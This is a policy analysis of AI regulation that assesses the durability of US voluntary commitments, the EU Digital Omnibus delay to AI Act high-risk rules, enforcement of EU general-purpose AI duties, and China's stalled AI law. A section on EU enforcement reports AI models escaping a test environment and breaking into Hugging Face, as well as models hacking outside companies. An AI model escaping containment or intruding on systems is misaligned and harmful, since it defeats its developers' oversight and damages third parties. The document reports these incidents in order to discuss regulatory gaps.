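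The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the change of president did not formally end them. Compliance was uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 signatories on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Those zeros may understate some companies' security, since a company can protect its weights well without publishing the details. Failures to publish are easier to see. Google, for example, released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until about three weeks later.

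The 2023 promises lasted best where a government body or law backed them. The AI Safety Institute provided a permanent office for outside testing, and California's SB 53 made a report with each new model a legal requirement. The promise to protect weights had no such backing, and compliance with it looked worst. That precedent suggests the parts of the Accord most likely to last are those also required by a law, a contract or a regulator.

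### What could carry the commitments past January 2029

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and a statute is the obvious way to bind his successor. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls legislation the durable fix because executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made". The Accord acknowledges that its measures might one day become law, and the bills now before Congress would go further by putting testing into statute.

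Developers could bind themselves sooner under California law. If a company included its auditor and internal safety team in the framework it publishes under SB 53, it could not lawfully drop them without revising the framework and publicly explaining why. Those steps would not be difficult, though, and a federal law overriding SB 53 could end the requirement.

Federal agencies could bind their AI vendors to the Accord's controls by writing them into contracts. A vendor that falsely certified compliance would risk triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also lets whistleblowers sue. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) cites California's new certification scheme for state AI vendors as an example of how requirements set for one purpose can affect the wider market. But the next administration could leave the terms out of new contracts, and the government can also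 use its buying power against safety limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Securities law is less exposed to a change of president. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements whoever runs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning mainly protects Anthropic from lawsuits and does not oblige it to reduce the risk. Disclosure would matter more if a company told investors that an independent auditor checked its safety controls, because it would then have to tell them if it dropped the auditor.

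The Accord's board committees may be harder to abandon than they look. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker that had no system for telling its board about food safety, after contaminated products killed three people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware companies, so their directors would risk similar lawsuits if they abolished a safety committee and a disaster followed.

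Common practice could also help voluntary commitments last. Ropes & Gray warns that widely adopted voluntary frameworks tend to become "de facto standards of care", meaning the precautions a court expects of a careful company in a negligence suit. A developer without an auditor would look careless if its rivals all had one, but that comparison would no longer count against it if they all dropped their auditors together. Auditing has the best chance of lasting because Illinois will require it every year from 2028, whoever is president, unless Congress overrides the state's law first.

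## What did the EU's Digital Omnibus delay, and what did it leave in place?

The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems by 16 months for some systems and a year for the rest. It left the duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which cover frontier models, on their original dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council can each block changes to the Act, which should make it harder to change than anything Trump has signed, but they rewrote parts of it before most of its duties had begun.

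### The original timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties began in stages to give companies and governments time to prepare. Bans on the most harmful uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behavior, took effect on 2 February 2025, and the GPAI duties in August 2025. Most of the other rules were due on 2 August 2026, and the last group of high-risk rules a year later.

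In the Act, "high-risk" refers to certain uses of AI, not to frontier models. A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, biometric identification and policing. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs outside certification under an EU law listed in Annex I. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, allow for human oversight and assess the system against the Act before selling it. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model has these duties, while the model's developer has the GPAI duties.

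### What the Omnibus changed

The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the Annex III duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and the Annex I duties from August 2027 to August 2028. The other delays are smaller. Companies whose image, audio, video or text generators were already on the market got four more months to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. Governments got another year to set up "regulatory sandboxes", supervised programs in which companies test new systems, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*.

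| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission fines on GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
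| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The delay also gives companies 16 more months to launch Annex III systems that may never have to meet the requirements. The Act covers a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design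 does not change.

The Omnibus also banned companies from selling AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or that create child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A person or company that uses an AI system violates the ban only by using it to create such material.

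Other duties survived in weaker form. The Act had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies must now "take measures to support" that understanding, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level. The registration duty changed less. A company that decides its system poses no significant risk, even though its use is listed in Annex III, must still enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but the final law keeps it and no longer makes the company summarize its reasons in the database. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, while journalists and campaigners will see only which exemption the company relied on.

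The Omnibus made several concessions to smaller firms. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies file simpler technical documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. It also lets most small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, which the Act had allowed only for the very smallest. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps the lower figure now applies, so a company with €150 million in turnover would risk at most €4.5 million. This lower cap does not apply to fines for banned practices.

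The Omnibus also eased the rules for manufacturers. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028, and how much protection remains will depend on those requirements.

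The Omnibus made the Act stronger in one respect. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the GPAI duties, is now the only regulator for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, banking and regulated products. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI builds it on its own models, but national authorities would supervise a hiring tool that another company built on the same models.

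The Omnibus specifies that the AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems and make their promises legally binding. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. The law requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

### How the delay came about

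The high-risk rules rely on technical standards, which turn general duties such as "appropriate human oversight" into specifications engineers can follow. A company that meets an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline maintained by the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

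Meanwhile, EU leaders were losing enthusiasm for regulation in general. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for holding back European technology companies in a September 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. Two months later, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten "omnibus" packages to loosen laws on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

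On 3 July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years on the high-risk rules and the GPAI duties. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause. In September Draghi also called for a pause, but only on the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

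On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules until it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available, followed by a transition period. The rules would begin at the latest in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for products. According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council both objected that companies would not know when the rules would start. They instead fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed. This gave companies certainty but removed any chance of an earlier start, which slow progress on standards had probably ruled out already.

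The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026. The Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both wanted the nudification ban, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had prompted to undress people in photographs.

The final talks stalled in late April over products with their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. Without a deal, the high-risk duties would have taken legal effect on 2 August with no harmonised standard available, which gave leverage to anyone willing to hold out for more. The deal included the machinery exemption, which AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes to lobbying by the German chancellor,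 Friedrich Merz, though a wiki is weak evidence for that.

The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by almost 150 votes since March, mainly because the right wanted the deal to go further. Three groups to the right of the center-right European People's Party cast 135 of the 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most Greens voted in favor, and only the Left group voted mainly against. Members of both groups had complained that the EU "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, though they welcomed the nudification ban, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

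### A repair or a concession?

Supporters describe the delay as a practical repair. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who helped steer the law through the Parliament, said it extended some timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture", as quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. There is good evidence for this view. The official standards were missing, and providers of biometric systems can assess their own products only if they follow such standards. Otherwise they need certification from an outside body, and few such bodies were ready.

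The chief executives also asked for a delay to the GPAI duties, and did not get it. The Code of Practice that helps GPAI providers comply had appeared in July 2025, a few weeks before those duties began, whereas companies had no such tool for the duties that the Omnibus delayed. The Code may not be why the GPAI date held, though, because the chief executives' letter arrived a month before the deadline, too late for the EU to pass a law changing it.

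Critics who see the delay as proof that EU deadlines give way to lobbying can point to several facts. The Commission ruled out a pause in July and proposed one in November. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, but it did not do so in time. It also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Late standards can't explain other parts of the Omnibus, such as the lower maximum fines for mid-caps or the weaker duty on AI literacy. Companies also send many of the experts who write the standards, so industry had some influence over the pace, though there is no good evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

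The missing standards probably explain why the delay passed with so little resistance, even from most Greens. The campaign for simplification better explains the law's other provisions. Companies asked for a two-year delay but got 16 months on the earliest duties, and the core requirements for high-risk systems are almost unchanged. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that changes the Left sees as generous are "more cosmetic than real" because companies will face much the same burden later.

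The delay also rewarded companies that had bet on a postponement, since competitors that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing over them. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the extra time. More companies may bet on a postponement next time, and if many are unprepared as the new date approaches, the case for another delay becomes stronger.

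### What happened after other EU delays

The EU has postponed major laws before, with mixed results. The table compares four well-known cases. They are not a random sample, and laws that slipped twice attract more attention than laws that started on time.

| Law | Original start | Start after the first delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trading rules (MiFID II) | 3 January 2017 | 3 January 2018 | The rules started on the new date |
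| Medical devices regulation | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | The rules started for new devices, but in 2023 the EU gave older devices until 2027 or 2028 |
| Sustainability reporting, second group of companies | Financial year 2025 | Financial year 2027 | In 2026 the EU exempted most of these companies |
| Deforestation regulation, large and medium companies | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | The EU delayed the start again, to 30 December 2026 |

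MiFID II is the most encouraging case. Regulators had not finished the data systems that the law depended on, so the EU gave them one more year, and the law took effect on the new date with a few short-term exceptions. Nobody with much influence was trying to rewrite it during the delay.

For sustainability reporting, by contrast, the Commission proposed two laws on the same day in February 2025. One postponed the reporting duties and the other cut them. EU officials called the postponement "stop the clock", the phrase the chief executives later used about AI. It passed within two months, which gave legislators time to negotiate the cuts before most companies had reported anything. The final version of the cuts limits the duties to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

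The deforestation regulation requires companies to show that goods such as coffee, cocoa and timber do not come from recently cleared forest. Producer countries and importers lobbied against it, and in late 2024 the EU postponed it to give them time to prepare. A year later the Commission warned that its own IT system could not handle the expected number of filings, and the Parliament and the Council agreed to delay the regulation by another year. They also told the Commission to look by April 2026 for ways to simplify the rules, which no company had yet had to follow.

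Like MiFID II's delay, the AI Act's had a technical cause that can be fixed, and the standards bodies have started to deliver. But the delay is also part of the simplification campaign that shrank sustainability reporting, and the Commission is still seeking changes to the Act. In December 2025 it proposed treating medical devices much as the Omnibus treats machinery, which would take another large group of products out of the Act's direct control. Alongside the Omnibus, it also began a wider review of EU digital law, which could lead to more amendments.

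In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the legislators told the Commission to have support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". As of October 2026, one standard had been published and the rest were still in development, so a second general delay is possible. Exempting particular industries one by one may be easier to defend, but it would do more lasting damage to the rules. Either change would need a new law. The first Omnibus took just over eight months, so at that pace the Commission would have to propose another by late March 2027 to stop the Annex III duties from starting that December.

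## How secure are the EU's duties on general-purpose AI models?

The Omnibus left the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models almost unchanged, and they are among the hardest frontier AI rules to repeal. Removing or postponing them would require all three EU institutions to act, but the Commission could weaken them much more easily.

### The timetable

For the first year of the duties, until August 2026, the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance the models they put on the EU market before the duties began. The Omnibus's final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends both articles that contain these dates but leaves their GPAI paragraphs unchanged. The table also lists the reviews that the Act schedules for later in the decade.

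| Date | What happens | Article | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models | 113 | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can investigate and fine providers | 88–94, 101, 113 | None |
| 2 August 2027 | Older models must comply | 111(3) | None |
| 2 August 2028 | Commission reports on whether the AI Office has enough powers and staff | 112(5) | None |
| 1 August 2029 | Commission's power to change the computing threshold renews, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 97 | Restated with the same end date |
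| 2 August 2029 | Commission reviews the whole Act and may propose amendments, then does so every four years | 112(3) | None |

The 2027 deadline matters little for most commercial chatbots, since developers usually retire a model within two or three years, but it matters more for models that anyone can download. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, for example, and people can keep using their copies even if Meta withdraws the model. Meta trained it with nearly four times the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

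### Why the Omnibus passed it by

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the GPAI duties had applied for three months. The EU often postpones rules before they start to apply, but suspending duties that companies are already meeting is harder to justify.

The practical reasons for delaying the high-risk rules did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models either. The Code of Practice was already available. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The duties also did not depend on national governments, which were slow to prepare for their role under the Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高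 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The GPAI chapter also has few opponents. The high-risk rules apply to banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers in every member state, whereas the strictest GPAI duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. Those developers can afford a great deal of lobbying, so their small number only partly explains the chapter's relative security.

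Concern about frontier models grew while the Omnibus was under negotiation. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and members of the European Parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on such systems. This made a late attempt to delay the GPAI duties less attractive, but it cannot explain why the Commission had left them alone five months earlier. The duties' early start date and the finished Code probably did more to protect them.

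### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the full signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

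Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Meta did sign the non-binding White House Accord a year later. The big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the EU's list of signatories either.

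No major developer has left the Commission's list of full signatories, which shrank from 28 names in an earlier version to 21 in a later one. Eight little-known signatories have gone and one has joined, and the Commission does not explain why.

A signatory that left the Code would still owe every duty in the Act, as Meta does. It would have to show compliance in its own way, and the regulator would probably watch it more closely. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Although both are voluntary, the Code is more secure than the Accord because a company that leaves the Accord has no underlying law to comply with.

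### How the duties could weaken without a vote

The Commission will probably come under pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold, which it has the power to change, though the Parliament or the Council could revoke that power. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, including European ones, so the chapter loses the advantage of having few opponents. A modest increase could be sensible, since it would spare smaller developers while still covering frontier models. The Commission can also exempt a single model above the threshold if the provider shows that it poses no systemic risk, and it can designate a smaller model that does pose such a risk.

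The Commission's guidelines can matter as much as the threshold. In July 2025 it said it would normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it could generate language, or images or video from text. It also said that everything a company develops from one large training run counts as the same model. A company that keeps improving a model it released before August 2025 could therefore argue that it has until August 2027 to comply. Few people outside the industry would notice if the Commission made interpretations like these more generous.

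Some of the most concrete requirements appear only in the Code. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A revised Code could lengthen these deadlines without any change to the Act.

The Omnibus made one small change to how the Commission judges codes. The Commission used to be able to approve a code through a formal act, which would have gone to a committee of national representatives for a vote. It now publishes its own assessment of whether a code is adequate, after taking account of advice from the AI Board, on which national governments sit. The legislators justified this by saying that codes have "limited legal effect". That is true on paper, but if the Commission judged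 a weaker Code adequate, it would in practice expect less from most of the industry. The Code is also temporary, because providers may rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard on the same duties.

The AI Office's size limits what it can enforce. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier that year, with support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. These teams must assess models from companies that spend billions of dollars a year on research. The Omnibus also gave the Office more duties, including supervising systems such as ChatGPT and answering national authorities' requests for action within four months. The Office can recover its costs from companies only after finding that they broke the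 rules on those systems. Its long-term staffing depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Besides fining providers, the Commission can now demand documents and arrange independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. As these powers took effect, the AI Office opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

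The Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to GPAI providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. If the term means the same for GPAI models, the Office began with the mildest formal tool it had.

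MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. There appear to have been two sets of questions. One, about copyright, including the public summary of training data, went to more than 30 companies. The other went to selected developers of the most advanced models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, said the Office had not sent questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. That may be a good use of a small staff, but the dialogue is private, so outsiders cannot see what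 it has achieved.

The requests were only a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission's tone hardened in September because of a series of incidents in which AI models had hacked outside companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

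By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents, according to Euronews reporting summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the two were expected to face investigative proceedings. This wording suggests that the October inquiry was informal and that no formal case had begun.

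In its first four months, the Commission asked questions and issued warnings but announced no fines, orders or compulsory model tests. This pace is not unusual for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that pace, a case opened this winter would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. The case could also end without a fine if the company offered binding commitments. Washington's threats of trade retaliation over EU digital rules give the Commission another reason to prefer a settlement.

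### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The incidents exposed a possible gap in EU oversight. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped lead the Parliament's work on the original Act, complained that the EU learned of this from "a company blog post", according to 高, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

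Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases, Constantin reported. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, as the marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows, and it exempts research and testing before a model's release. This suggests that a hack by an unreleased model falls outside the Act. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of those models, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The stronger reading is probably that a company with such a model already on the market must manage the risks of developing it further, but a court could find that this duty does not cover a wholly new model.

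Timing is also an obstacle for the Hugging Face case. The reporting duty applied in July but the power to fine did not, so OpenAI could argue that a penalty would be retroactive. Incidents after 2 August would test the duty without this problem.

If the Commission took a narrow view or lost in court, models could go largely unregulated in the EU when they are most dangerous. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

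### Who wants to reopen the chapter

Neither the Commission nor the legislators appear to have proposed reopening the chapter, and most of the public debate is about how strictly to enforce it. The Commission says the existing law is enough. Regnier said in September that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such evidence could later support tighter rules.

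The pressure to loosen the chapter comes mostly from companies and the United States. Google signed the Code but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Code and the Act could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Bertuzzi reported that in 2025 the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. European governments have been quieter about this chapter. The Commission's wider review of digital law would give opponents of the GPAI duties their easiest chance to loosen them.

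Asking for an amendment is risky for people who want stricter rules. Once the Commission proposes one, the Parliament and the Council could use it to cut duties, just as they used the Omnibus to add the nudification ban. Closing the testing gap through a guideline would avoid that risk, but it would not bind the courts.

The question will come up anyway in the review due by August 2029. European elections are due that June, so the outgoing Commission will probably write the report and a new one will decide whether to act on it.

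## Why has China not passed a unified AI law?

In June 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced plans for a national AI law by listing a draft among the bills it was preparing. By May 2025 the draft was no longer on the list. The law had never had a deadline, so China could postpone it without a vote, whereas the EU needed eight months of negotiation to delay its high-risk rules. In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation, but the legislature had not scheduled a bill for that year.

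### What the plans list

Each year, the State Council, whose ministries draft many of China's bills, publishes a plan listing the bills it intends to submit. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) publishes its own yearly plan of the bills it intends to review.

The State Council's 2023 legislative plan, released on 6 June, included a draft AI law to be submitted to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*). Caixin Global (2023) linked the listing to the rapid spread of ChatGPT and similar tools. The 2024 plan listed the draft again, as a "preparatory" project, according to the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs (2024).

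The published text of the State Council's 2025 legislative plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), does not mention an AI law. It lists 16 bills for submission and 25 more in preparation, but on AI it contains only one short sentence, 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI"). The research firm Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". In fact it moved down, from a named draft to a general area of work. The new wording was probably deliberate, because the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved the plan. However, the published version is abridged, and the full one could contain items that outsiders have not seen.

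The NPC Standing Committee never named an AI law in its own plans. Its 2024 work plan, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), scheduled 39 bills for review and then listed preparatory projects. AI came at the end of that list, after the named laws, as one of several subjects for which "relevant parties" should do research and drafting. The wording on AI was nearly identical in *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025) and *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026).

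| Plan | Date | How AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | June 2023 | Draft AI law, in preparation |
| Standing Committee, 2023–2028 | September 2023 | No named law; AI is one of several areas where unlisted bills may be added |
| Standing Committee, 2024 | April 2024 | Unnamed preparatory project |
| State Council, 2024 | May 2024 | Draft AI law, in preparation |
| Standing Committee, 2025 | April 2025 | Unnamed preparatory project |
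| State Council, 2025 | May 2025 | "Advance legislative work"; no named law |
| Standing Committee, 2026 | April 2026 | Unnamed preparatory project |
| State Council, 2026 | May 2026 | "Accelerate comprehensive legislation" |

### What a listing commits anyone to

The State Council's main list assigns each bill to a ministry. In the 2025 plan, for example, the Ministry of Commerce was responsible for revising the Foreign Trade Law. The plan lists no drafter for bills in preparation. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the State Council would submit the AI law for review in 2024, but listing a bill as in preparation is a much weaker commitment.

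The Standing Committee's yearly plans have three groups. Bills in the first are already under review, and those in the second should have their first review that year. The third, preparatory group is for projects to be reviewed "as circumstances allow" (视情安排). NPC Observer (2024), a website that tracks the legislature, calls these "backup projects" and expects most of those that name a specific law to pass eventually. Subjects listed without a named law, such as AI, are at an even earlier stage.

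A five-year plan sets out the agenda for each Standing Committee's term. The current plan, which runs to 2028, has 130 projects in two categories. Category I contains 79 bills that the committee plans to take up during the term, and Category II has 51 that it will take up when conditions are "ripe". A third category holds broad subjects that need more study. According to NPC Observer, the Party's central leadership must approve these plans, but they are non-binding guidelines for the committee.

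AI is not among the 130 projects in the five-year legislative plan of September 2023. It appears in a paragraph at the end of Category I that lets the committee add bills to carry out Party decisions, in areas such as national security, military development and the "healthy development" of AI. The leadership could therefore add an AI law at any time. It did this with a law to promote private business, which was missing from the plan, appeared on the 2024 schedule and passed in April 2025.

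### What changed in 2026

In its March 2026 annual report to the full Congress, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026), the NPC Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation. China Daily's English summary, *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026), uses the phrase "strengthen research on legislation" for AI, but refers to making or advancing laws on state-owned assets and cross-border corruption.

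At the same session the Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter article (aisafetychina, 2026), reports that the plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better AI laws and ethics guidelines, and a system to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. The plan commits the government to improving these tools but not to passing a single law. The article concludes that a comprehensive law is not imminent and that legislators will probably keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did when they amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

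The State Council used stronger language two months later, pledging in its 2026 plan to "accelerate comprehensive legislation" on AI, as quoted by techieray (2026) in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*. The plan also promises better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, repeated the pledge at a press conference on 27 May, according to 冀 (2026) in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

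The phrase 综合性立法 ("comprehensive legislation") is vaguer than the "draft AI law" of 2023. The word 立法 ("legislation") also covers regulations that the State Council issues itself. The government could therefore keep its promise with a State Council regulation, which it could later rewrite without the legislature. Wu spoke of speeding up research, which is an earlier stage than submitting a draft.

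### The scholars' drafts

The government has not published a draft AI law, so the best guides to what one might contain are two unofficial proposals, each written by a group of academics. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes them as competing responses to the State Council's announcement.

Researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published the first version of a model AI law in August 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) would create a national AI office and a "negative list" of high-risk AI. Developers would need a government license for any work on listed AI, including research. A second version, published in April 2024, kept the licenses and required only registration for AI outside the list, which the law firm Akin Gump described as a way to avoid excessive compliance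 burdens.

The model law also puts extra duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The developers would have to publish a yearly social responsibility report and let a body made up mainly of outsiders supervise their work. These duties are the nearest Chinese counterpart to the outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

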